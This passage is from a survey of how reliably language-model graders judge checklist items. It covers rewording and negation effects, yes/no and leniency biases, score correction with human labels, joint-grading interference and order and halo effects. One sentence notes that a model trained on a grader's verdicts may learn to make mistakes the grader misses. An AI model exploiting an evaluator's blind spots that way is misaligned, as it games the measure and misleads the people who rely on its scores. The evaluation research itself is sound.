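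These figures come from rewording the grader's general instruction, not a checklist item, and none of the 25 graders is an OpenAI model. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing. This matters because Bellibatlu and colleagues had already withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one wording reversed the meaning of yes and no and made graders look less consistent than they were.

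Han and Kim (2026), who also wrote *Agreement Without Alignment*, reworded the items themselves in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. They wrote 12 rules for emotional-support conversations, each in four forms: a direct statement, the same rule expressed through negation, a conditional ("if the client has not asked for advice, ..."), and a version that turned the condition into an exception at the end. The conversations were in Korean, and the items were in Korean or English.

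Six low-cost graders gave different verdicts on the direct and negated forms of an item in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean. For the conditional and exception forms, the rates were 11.0% in English and 14.9% in Korean. These rates include ordinary noise, which was substantial for one grader, GPT-5.4 nano. Claude wrote all the items, and no person checked them before the test.

In one case, the negated item was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the summary but applied the rule backwards and marked the item as violated. It judged the item correctly when the wording was changed to "The counsellor summarizes in the final turn", which avoids the double negative.

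Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, and three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same scope, exceptions and threshold. After subtracting noise, the researchers found that rewording changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts for four small graders. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy had the largest effect for three of the graders, changing up to 9.1% of verdicts.

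### Predicting verdicts without the response

A more serious problem would be a grader whose verdicts depend on the item and only a little on the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested for this with HealthBench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B graded the answers item by item. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the item, without the conversation or the response.

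The classifier predicted 82.6% to 90.0% of the verdicts correctly, depending on which model had written the responses. One verdict is much more common than the other, so always guessing it would be right 78.3% to 89.4% of the time on the main HealthBench set, and would be more accurate than the classifier for two of the four models.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so always guessing the same verdict scores 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88. It also stayed above 0.5 when Bagaria and colleagues trained it on one HealthBench set and tested it on another. Classifiers trained on verdicts for ResearchRubrics also did better than chance.

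Even a perfect grader's verdicts would correlate with the wording of items to some extent. Most replies to a medical question will meet "advises seeing a doctor", while few will meet "gives the dose of clotting factor in units per kilogram", and a classifier can learn that difference from correct verdicts. The words "fails" and "not" were more common in items that Qwen marked as not met, but HealthBench's penalty items could explain this without any grader bias. An item such as "fails to recommend emergency care" describes a fault, so if most responses avoid the fault, "not met" is usually the right answer.

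Differences in difficulty could explain the result, so Bagaria and colleagues ran two more experiments. In the first, they took 500 conversations with one item each and had Mistral-7B, another small model, write one response that met the item and one that violated it. In the second, they took 1,000 conversations with responses from Gemma and Llama, kept each response, and had Mistral-7B reverse the item. A grader that follows both the item and the response should change its verdict each time.

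| Qwen's two verdicts | Response reversed (493 valid pairs) | Item reversed, Gemma's responses | Item reversed, Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed as expected | 37.7% | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Changed in the wrong direction | 17.8% | not counted | not counted |
| Met both times | 21.7% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Not met both times | 22.7% | 82.4% | 64.7% |

Qwen graded these responses badly in the first experiment. It gave the intended verdict on 591 of 986 individual responses, or 60%, when guessing would get 50%. Relying on the item's wording can't explain all the errors, because a grader that ignored the responses would give both versions the same verdict, and Qwen preferred the wrong response in 17.8% of pairs. Random variation probably contributed, since the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary. Bagaria and colleagues did not measure how often Qwen changed its verdict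 on an identical prompt. Mistral-7B may also have written some responses that did not turn out as intended. The researchers inspected the pairs but report no independent verdicts on them.

The second experiment looks worse for Qwen but is harder to interpret, because an item can be reversed in two ways. The reversal of "advises the user to see a doctor" could be "does not advise the user to see a doctor", in which case exactly one of the two is true of any response. It could also be "advises the user not to see a doctor". A response that never mentions doctors meets neither the original item nor this second reversal, so "not met" is correct both times. Bagaria and colleagues checked that the meaning had been reversed, but reversals of the second kind would pass that check. "Not met" both times is by far the most common result in the table, as one would expect if many reversals were of the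 second kind, but a general tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern.

Bagaria and colleagues write that the fault is not due to limited model capacity, but they tested only one grader, which has 7 billion parameters. Their experiments are good evidence against using that model as a HealthBench grader, but much weaker evidence against trusting larger ones.

### Tests on frontier graders

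Two changes to these experiments would make them a fair test of stronger graders. For the reversals, people rather than models should write pairs of items in which exactly one must be true, and people should also label the responses. Researchers should also run each prompt several times to measure noise. If a grader still gave both items the same verdict much more often than noise could explain, it would have the same fault as the graders already tested.

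Researchers could train one version of the classifier on the grader's verdicts and another on physicians' verdicts for the same responses. If item difficulty explains the predictions, both versions should be about equally accurate. If the grader relies too much on wording, its verdicts should be easier to predict than the physicians', and so should its mistakes. HealthBench already includes the physicians' verdicts needed for this comparison.

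No study discussed here has run either test on a frontier grader, but some have come close. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim also ran Claude Opus 5.5 on their constructed test cases. With English items, its verdict never changed between the direct and negated forms, and it changed in 2.2% of cases between the conditional and exception forms. With Korean items, the rates were 3.5% and 0%. Opus 5.5 had the advantage of reasoning before it answered, and 9.5% of its verdicts were missing, mostly because it ran out of space.

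Weng and colleagues found that the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol changed no more often after an equivalent rewording of the policy than when the same policy was repeated. When the policy became more lenient, 59% of its verdicts changed, all from unsafe to safe. The model therefore responded to changes in meaning but not in phrasing, the reverse of what Bagaria and colleagues reported for Qwen. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changes came on clear cases under equivalent rewordings. Those changes may be ordinary noise, since its verdicts changed just as often with no rewording.

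Individual mistakes by strong graders do sometimes resemble the fault. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, an item required the output to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English, applying a sensible general rule instead of the item. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite kind of error by rejecting an answer that described a required filter for not calling the filter a necessary safeguard, wording the item did not require.

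## Graders that lean towards yes or towards no

Even when an item is clear, a grader may favour one answer over the other. Survey researchers have long studied this problem in people as acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The same person might agree with both "I rarely feel sad" and "I often feel sad". Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a classic estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that the size of the effect is around 10%. People may agree to avoid contradicting the authority behind a questionnaire, or to save effort.

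Researchers disagree about whether plain yes/no questions have the same problem. Smith (2009), in a methodological report for the US General Social Survey, notes that Krosnick expected them to, but that earlier experiments by Schuman and Presser suggested they don't.

The standard remedy is to reverse-key half of the items. A loneliness questionnaire might include both "I often feel alone" and "I have plenty of company". Someone who agrees with everything then scores as lonely on one item and not lonely on the other, so they end up in the middle of the scale. Researchers can also name both options in the question, as in "Is the weather good or bad?"

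A checklist item has a right answer, at least in principle, so a grader's lean shows up as false credit for items the response doesn't meet or missed credit for items it does. In surveys, where questions usually have no right answer, acquiescence shows up only as contradictions between a person's answers.

A grader can give false credit because it favours the word "yes" or because it is lenient towards the response. Both biases push the verdict towards "yes" on an item such as "names the warning signs". On a reverse-keyed item such as "gives a reckless dose", where "yes" loses points, favouring "yes" lowers the score, while leniency pushes the verdict towards "no". Many of the conflicting findings about models come from studies that measured different biases.

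### Asking the same question both ways

Braun gave five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts, plus sets in German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. The table shows how often each model's answers to the English questions were equivalent to "void".

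| Model | Neutral: "void" | "Is it valid?": no | "Do you agree?": no | "Do you disagree?": yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 2,004 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 2,660 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,918 |

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The plain yes/no question fits this, since all five models said "no" more often than they had picked "void" in the neutral version, but the "disagree" version does not. Braun compares the "no" answers there with the neutral choices of "void", even though "no, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o picked "valid" 2,129 times in the neutral version but said "no" only 1,476 times in the "disagree" version. The other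 four models also said "no" less often than they had picked "valid".

Every yes/no version moved every model towards "void", whether "void" meant answering "no" or "yes". Part of this shift may come from the neutral version, which always listed "valid" first and may have drawn models towards that option.

Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions avoids the need for a neutral baseline. A model with no lean would answer "yes" to half of these questions, because "yes" to one version implies "no" to the other. In English, the four open models answered "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. The range was 53% to 81% in Polish and 43% to 67% in German. By this measure, most of the models lean towards "yes" in English, the opposite of Braun's conclusion.

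*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as graders with the same kind of paired question. For example, each grader decided whether a text was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. The 3,300 cases covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to help with something prohibited). The share of pairs with contradictory answers ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B.

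A grader can contradict itself by answering "yes" to both versions of a question or "no" to both. Hwang and colleagues give an example of a double "yes", but that was not the general pattern. Their index of agreement was slightly positive for the Llama graders (0.2 to 2.4 percentage points), slightly negative for the OpenAI graders (-0.6 to -1.4), and far lower for Qwen 2.5 3B (-18.2). Because the index is relative to an average, a positive value does not prove that a grader answered "yes" more than half the time. The index does match Braun's counts in placing the Llama models further towards "yes" than GPT-4o.

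The lean also depended on the task. Questions about toxicity and grammar drew more yeses, while questions about jailbreaks and truthfulness drew more noes. A grader that leans one way on a writing checklist may therefore lean the other way on a safety checklist.

### Lenient graders and harsh ones

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested how lenient language models are as graders. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, and 14 models labelled each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it. The researchers had added five of those six to an existing dataset, and labelling the feedback from those five took about 200 hours.

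Most of the graders recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 graders.

Using more graders did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then marked feedback as invalid whenever at least four graders objected, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose that threshold.

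*Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) reports the opposite lean. Six open models graded 92 students' diagrams of a software system against a 40-item checklist, giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Most gave lower marks than the teaching assistants. The average difference per item was -0.087 for Qwen3-80B, or about 3.5 points lower out of 40, and -0.045 for GLM 4.7. Gemma3-27b was close to the teaching assistants at -0.007, though it was too generous on some of the hardest items.

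Several differences between the two studies could explain this:

- **The reference.** In the diagram study, a grader looks harsh if the teaching assistants were generous. The study itself does not treat their marks as the truth, and attributes some of the difference to the models reading the items more literally.
- **The evidence.** The assistants saw the students' drawings, while the models read a text description produced by a program. That program could not reliably attach free text to the right part of a diagram, so a model could have marked an item down because the evidence was missing.
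- **The share of good work.** Only about 7.5% of the feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues was invalid. A grader that has learned to expect good feedback could do well on overall accuracy while missing most of the mistakes.
- **The framing.** Jain and colleagues' prompt presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's, which may have encouraged deference. The diagrams were students' exam answers.

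These findings don't contradict the paired-question results. The graders in these two studies chose between "valid" and "invalid" or gave marks out of 1, instead of answering yes or no, so these studies provide little evidence about acquiescence. The graders also differed between studies, which alone can change the direction of the lean.

### How much the grader matters

The clearest evidence comes from giving different graders the same responses. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, using the majority verdict of three frontier models as the reference. Percentages in the table are shares of all verdicts.

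| Grader | Medical: false credit | Medical: missed credit | Science: false credit | Science: missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

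A grader's errors change the average share of items met by the false credit minus the missed credit. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, two graders can make very different numbers of errors and still give similar averages. On medical prompts, GPT-5's errors raise the average by 1.4 percentage points and Qwen3-30B-A3B's raise it by 36.1.

These percentages are shares of all items, so the rate at which a grader passes unmet items also depends on how many items are unmet. Suppose that 40% of the medical items were met and 60% were unmet. Qwen3-30B-A3B would then pass 37.1/60, or 62%, of the unmet items and miss 1.0/40, or 2.5%, of the met ones. GPT-5 would pass 7.3% of the unmet items and miss 7.5% of the met ones.

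The reference models also lean towards yes or no. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of the three frontier models with the other two on medical prompts, GPT-5.4 gave 1.0% false credit and missed 3.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave 3.8% and missed 0.9%. If GPT-5.4 had been the only reference, the other graders would probably have looked more lenient.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared newer graders with human labels. Two investment bankers independently judged 2,464 items on spreadsheets, presentations and other work by AI agents, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. They marked 66.3% of the items as met. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly passed about 115 items and wrongly failed about 111, so its errors almost cancelled and its score was 66.4%. GPT-6.1-Sol, running in the same grading software, wrongly passed about 22 and wrongly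 failed about 266, for a score of 56.4%. The two graders were about equally good by F1, which accounts for both kinds of error (0.864 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 for GPT-6.1-Sol).

The software also affected the score. When Gemini 3 Flash followed a more fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing which files to inspect, it wrongly passed 296 items and wrongly failed 159, which raised the score to 71.8%. The same work could therefore score from 56% to 72%.

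A grader's strictness also changes with the kind of work it grades. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4 was strict on records of coding work, often treating optional steps as required, but accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse. An evaluator who tested either grader on only one of these kinds of work would have misjudged how strict it was on the other kind.

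The effect of asking a grader to be stricter is hard to predict. In the same study, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), which covers two computer-science exams, found that the single word "strict" lowered the grades Gemma-3-27B gave much more than "rigorous" or "exacting" did, although a person might treat the three as synonyms.

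### What a lean does to the score

Let $p$ be the share of items that a response truly meets. Let $T$ be the probability that the grader says "yes" to a met item, and $F$ the probability that it says "yes" to an unmet one. If all items have equal weight and "yes" always earns credit, the expected score is

$$S = pT + (1-p)F$$

The first term is the credit for met items and the second is false credit. Rearranging gives

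$$S = F + p(T-F)$$

A response that meets none of the checklist items still scores $F$, and each additional point of true quality raises the score by only $T-F$ points. A lenient grader therefore raises low scores and compresses the differences between responses.

With $T = 0.96$ and $F = 0.75$, roughly the rates that Jain and colleagues found, a response that truly meets 60% of the items scores

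$$0.60 \times 0.96 + 0.40 \times 0.75 = 0.876$$

A response that meets 40% scores 0.834, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 4.2. The better response still scores higher on average, but random variation can hide the gap much more easily. If verdicts were independent, an evaluator would need about 12 times as many to detect the difference with the same confidence.

The grader inflates scores more when the responses are worse. If 92.5% of the items are truly met, about the share of valid feedback in the study by Jain and colleagues, the same grader marks 94.4% as met, an error of less than 2 points. An evaluator could check that average against human marks, find it nearly right, and then use the grader on a weaker model, whose true score of 40% would appear as 83.4%.

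### What reverse-keyed items can fix

Now suppose that half of the items are reverse-keyed, and that the response is as good on the requirements behind them as on the others. A reversed item describes a fault, so it is true for a share $1-p$ of the items, and "no" earns the credit. The expected score on that half is

$$1 - \left[(1-p)T + pF\right]$$

Averaging the two halves gives

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(T-F)$$

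The table applies this to the grader above and to a better one, whose rates are close to Gemini 3 Flash's in the banking study.

| Grader | True score | No items reversed | Half of the items reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.96$, $F = 0.75$ | 60% | 87.6% | 52.1% |
| $T = 0.96$, $F = 0.75$ | 40% | 83.4% | 47.9% |
| $T = 0.93$, $F = 0.14$ | 60% | 61.4% | 57.9% |
| $T = 0.93$, $F = 0.14$ | 40% | 45.6% | 42.1% |

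Reversing half of the items removes the upward shift, so a response that truly meets half of the items scores exactly 50%. But the gap between the two responses is still 4.2 points with the weaker grader, because this doesn't help the grader tell met items from unmet ones. Reversing items can also make an individual score less accurate. At a true score of 60%, the better grader's score was only 1.4 points too high before the reversal and is 2.1 points too low after it.

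This result assumes that $T$ and $F$ are the same for both kinds of item. That is true if the grader favours the word "yes", but not if it is lenient. A lenient grader that passes 75% of bad work will also overlook 75% of the faults described by reversed items. It answers "no" to those items, which gives the response credit, so both halves of the checklist score 87.6% and reversing items does not change the score.

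Comparing a response's scores on the ordinary and reversed items can help to identify a grader that leans towards yes or no. The grader that favours "yes" would give the 60% response 87.6% on the ordinary items and 16.6% on the reversed ones, a gap that is hard to explain by the response's quality. If both scores are high, the grader may be lenient or the response may be good, and only labelled data can show which.

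Negation can change $T$ and $F$ in other ways. A grader may misread a double negative, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the counsellor's summary in the previous section. A grader can confirm that a reply mentions a warning sign by finding one, but it has to check the whole reply to confirm that it contains no dangerous advice. The reversed item must also be a true opposite, and many of those that Bagaria and colleagues used may not have been.

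Graders may also confuse "met" with "good". The grading prompt used by Mahmoud and colleagues explains that a good response should be marked "not met" on an item that describes something undesirable, and gives examples such as "Is overly verbose". A grader that ignores this instruction and marks a concise answer "met" because the answer is good will take points away from it.

Many checklists have little or no such protection. CheckEval has no reverse-keyed items, so a lean towards "yes" raises every score. HealthBench has penalty items, but they don't mirror its positive items. Most penalties describe faults that few responses commit, so the two kinds of item have very different values of $p$ and the shifts don't cancel exactly.

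### Reversing a rating scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on numerical ratings in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They had seven graders rate responses once with 5 as the best score and once with 1 as the best, then subtracted the reversed ratings from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale) to make the two sets comparable. After this conversion, a grader that followed the score descriptions would have the same rating in both sets.

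Kim and colleagues also repeated the normal scale unchanged so that they could subtract ordinary noise, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for rewording. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 both matched about 81% of their ratings after the reversal. But on the repeated normal scale, Gemma matched 97.7% of its ratings and GPT-5.4 matched 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and only 4.2 for GPT-5.4.

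Across the seven graders and five benchmarks, reversal caused a drop of more than 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations. On the summaries, most graders were least affected when checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, and more affected when rating coherence or relevance. Graders may be less influenced by the numbers when they have something definite to check against.

Averaging the two directions brought ratings closer to human ones in 13 of 14 comparisons, and improved accuracy on pairs in 17 of 21. These gains are relative to a single rating, and averaging any two ratings would remove some noise, so the reversal may not account for all of the improvement. The method also requires twice as many ratings. Kim and colleagues did not test yes/no verdicts, so their results show that graders respond to the numbers on a scale, but not that reverse-keyed checklist items would help.

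### Correcting a score with labelled data

An evaluator who knows $T$ and $F$ can solve the score equation for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{S - F}{T - F}$$

For the 60% response above, this gives (0.876 - 0.75) / (0.96 - 0.75) = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model graders, together with a confidence interval.

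To estimate the two rates, people label a sample of items without seeing the grader's verdicts. $T$ is the share of truly met items that the grader passed, and $F$ is the share of truly unmet items that it passed. Suppose the sample has 100 of each, and the grader passes 96 of the met items and 75 of the unmet ones. With a sample this small, the estimate of $F$ could easily be off by 5 points. If $F$ is actually 0.70, the corrected score should be 67.7% instead of 60%, and if it is 0.80, the corrected score should be 47.5%. For the better grader, with $F$ around 0.14, an error of the same size only moves the corrected score to between 57% and 62%.

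*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the more general point that the correction becomes unstable when $T-F$ is small. The formula therefore works best for accurate graders, which need less correction. With a poor grader, the money is probably better spent on a larger labelled sample or a different grader.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. In a labelled sample of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 called 61 of the 70 similar pairs similar, so $T$ was 0.87. It also called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so $F$ was 0.03. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by redrawing the papers and both rates 10,000 times, so the intervals included the uncertainty from the labelled sample. They had to assume that the rates from the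 164 pairs held for all 65,704 pairs.

That assumption is the method's main weakness. The rates may differ between easy and difficult items, or between models that make obvious mistakes and models that make subtle ones. The grader's strictness can differ between coding and research reports, so labels from one task may give the wrong correction on another. Training a model on the grader's verdicts can also change the rates, because the model may learn to make mistakes the grader misses.

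Jain and colleagues tested how well a correction carries over from one model to another. They used the same score equation to fit the quality of all 14 feedback writers and the error rates of all 14 graders together. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. Labels for one writer reduced it to about the level of the four-vote rule, and labels for five writers reduced it to 1.2 points on the remaining one. The error rates were apparently stable enough for the correction to carry over here, but all the writers did the same task on the same programs.

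A safer option is to have people label some responses from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++ that uses these labels. It starts with the human score on the labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's scores on that sample and on the full set. Suppose people mark 58% of the sampled items as met, while the grader marks 86% of them and 87.6% of the full set. With a full adjustment, the estimate is 58 + (87.6 - 86), or 59.6%. In practice, the method scales the adjustment to reduce random error. The evaluator needs new labels for each model but need not assume that the grader treats all models alike.

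Some human labelling is unavoidable when a grader finds no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, for which the grader reported a 0% failure rate. Either there were no failures or the grader missed them all, and the formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

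## How items affect one another when graded together

A checklist score is the sum of the grader's verdicts, treated as if the grader had reached each one independently. Whether it did depends partly on how many items it saw at once.

### Three ways to run a grader

In separate grading, each call contains one item and returns one verdict, as in HealthBench. In joint grading, one call contains the whole checklist and returns a verdict on every item. In total-only grading, the grader reads the whole checklist but returns a single number. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tried all three in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their total-only prompt asks for the fraction of items met, such as 2/3. An evaluator who has only that fraction can't check individual verdicts or apply weights.

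*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) used a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations, which had an average of 11.5 items each. At that average, grading one model on all 5,000 conversations takes about 57,500 calls with separate grading and 5,000 with joint or total-only grading. Comparing ten models takes about 575,000 calls with separate grading and 50,000 with either of the other methods.

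Grading each checklist item in a separate call costs more than grading all the items together, but the cost rises much less than the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts from each of three inexpensive graders. Separate grading took 4.9 times as many calls as joint grading but cost only 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna ($1.84 against $1.01) and Gemini 3.8 Flash ($20.59 against $11.52). With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it cost 1.2 times as much, though a change in the companies running the model may have affected that figure. Rao and Callison-Burch think cost rises less than the number of calls mainly because a grader has to reason about every item in either mode, and this output makes up much of the cost. Longer checklists widen the cost gap between the two modes. On chemistry answers with about seven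 items each, separate grading cost 2.3 times as much with Luna.

### When other items change a verdict

Grading items together saves money, but it can change the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* calls this rubric interference and measures it by having four open models grade the same HealthBench responses twice, once with the items together and once with each item separately, using at most ten items per response. By its strictest measure, exact match, every verdict on a response must stay the same. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the four models, met that standard on only 36% of responses.

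That figure overstates the problem for any single item. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 88.7% of items, so about one verdict in nine changed. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, the chance that all ten do is $0.887^{10}$, or about 30%.

The researchers also compared small sets of items with larger ones, shuffled the items, and added items from unrelated conversations. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with items rated from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint ratings differed from its separate ratings by an average of 0.20 points when it graded two items together and 0.36 when it graded eight. Adding unrelated items changed at least one of its ratings for 80% of responses, even though those items could not have helped it understand the response.

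In one case, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factuality when it graded that item alone, because the idea was accurate but had no citation. When it also graded comprehension and readability in the same call, it wrote that the answer gave no factual evidence and lowered the factuality rating to 2. It also raised the comprehension rating from 3 to 4. Interference can therefore move two items on the same response in opposite directions, and the total score may not show these changes.

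The researchers take the agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, which was at least 98%, as evidence that the shifts aren't noise, but the graders always chose the most likely next word, which leaves little room for random variation. A harmless change to the prompt would be a better baseline. *Judged in Company* (2026) used such baselines to study a related problem, the grading of several texts in one call. In its earlier test on online comments, grading in batches changed 13% to 21% of decisions, while renaming the labels in the prompt changed 0.9% to 3.2%. In the main test, regrouping the texts changed 11% to 22% of decisions, but accuracy changed so little that most validation checks would not have detected the effect.

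Grading items together can change a verdict without making it worse. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of items when grading separately and 81.5% when grading jointly. Two smaller graders agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when grading jointly. Qwen3-8B rose from 72.9% to 77.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 70.2% to 72.6%. Related items can supply useful context, such as the link to kidney function that a dosing item loses when it is split.

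The study's proposed fix, SARA, trains the grader to reason about each item as if it were the only one. The grader first writes a joint evaluation of all the items. A slowly updated copy of the same model then processes the part of that evaluation about each item, given only that item. Training moves the grader's word probabilities towards the copy's and requires no human labels. The table shows how closely joint and separate verdicts agreed on HealthBench before and after training.

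| Grader | Same verdict, before | Same verdict, after | Exact match, before | Exact match, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.0% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 87.4% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 90.3% | 34% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 88.1% | 36% | 36% |

SARA worked better on ResearchQA, where it raised Qwen3-8B's exact match from 22% to 59%. But it treats the separate verdicts as correct, which can make a grader worse. On HealthBench, the agreement between Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts and GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% before training to 73.1% after, close to the rate for its separate verdicts.

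Newer graders also change their verdicts between joint and separate grading, although much of the change is noise. In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, switching modes changed the verdict on 24.3% of items for Luna, 22.6% for DeepSeek and 11.6% for Gemini. Repeating the joint calls on a tenth of the texts changed 13.8% of verdicts for Luna, 12.1% for DeepSeek and 7.4% for Gemini. In that sample, switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the call, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. Most of these verdicts were ratings on a scale. The two modes ran eight days apart, so model updates may account for some of the difference.

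Repeatedly grading the same items together cannot show whether they affect one another's verdicts. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, puts around a hundred items in one prompt and found the verdicts reasonably stable over three runs. Every run contained the same items, so any influence the items had on one another would have been stable too.

### The order of the items

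Joint grading also forces the evaluator to choose an order for the criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a criterion's position in the list affects its rating. They used six open graders to rate 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four, all on a scale of 1 to 5. They rotated and reversed the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position.

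The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. Xu and colleagues measured its size by subtracting each criterion's average rating in its worst position from its average in its best. Averaged over the criteria in a dataset, this gap ranged from 0.21 points for Gemma-3-12B to 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B, both on the summaries. The largest gap for any single criterion was 0.80 points, a fifth of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of several positions.

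Averaging ratings over different item orders brought them significantly closer to human ratings in 6 of 12 cases, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. The biggest improvement was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.29, but most gains were below 0.04. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so shuffling the items is enough.

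The graders in this experiment gave numerical scores without explanations, which may have made them more sensitive to order. Xu and colleagues did not test yes/no items. A small shift that turns a 3 into a 4 might not change a clear yes/no verdict, but it could change a borderline one.

### The halo effect

Verdicts can also become correlated through the halo effect, in which the grader's general impression of a reply influences the verdict on each item. For example, if a reply to a worried parent is warm and well organised, the grader may be quicker to accept a vague sentence as a list of warning signs. Edward Thorndike described the effect in human raters in 1920.

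High correlations between items don't prove halo, because good writers tend to do well on both grammar and argument. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two in an audit with hypotheses and decision rules fixed before data collection. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on five competencies, three times each. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the competency. For one grader, let $x_{ec}$ be the mark for essay $e$ on competency $c$, $\hat x_{ec}$ the predicted mark, and $s_{ec}$ the expected spread around it. The standardised residual is

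$$z_{ec} = \frac{x_{ec} - \hat x_{ec}}{s_{ec}}$$

Halo is the average correlation between residuals across all ten pairs of competencies. Suppose the model predicts 120 out of 200 for both grammar and argument, and the grader gives 160 for both, so each residual is 40. One such essay proves nothing, but if unexpectedly high grammar marks keep coming with unexpectedly high argument marks, the essays' estimated quality can't explain the pattern.

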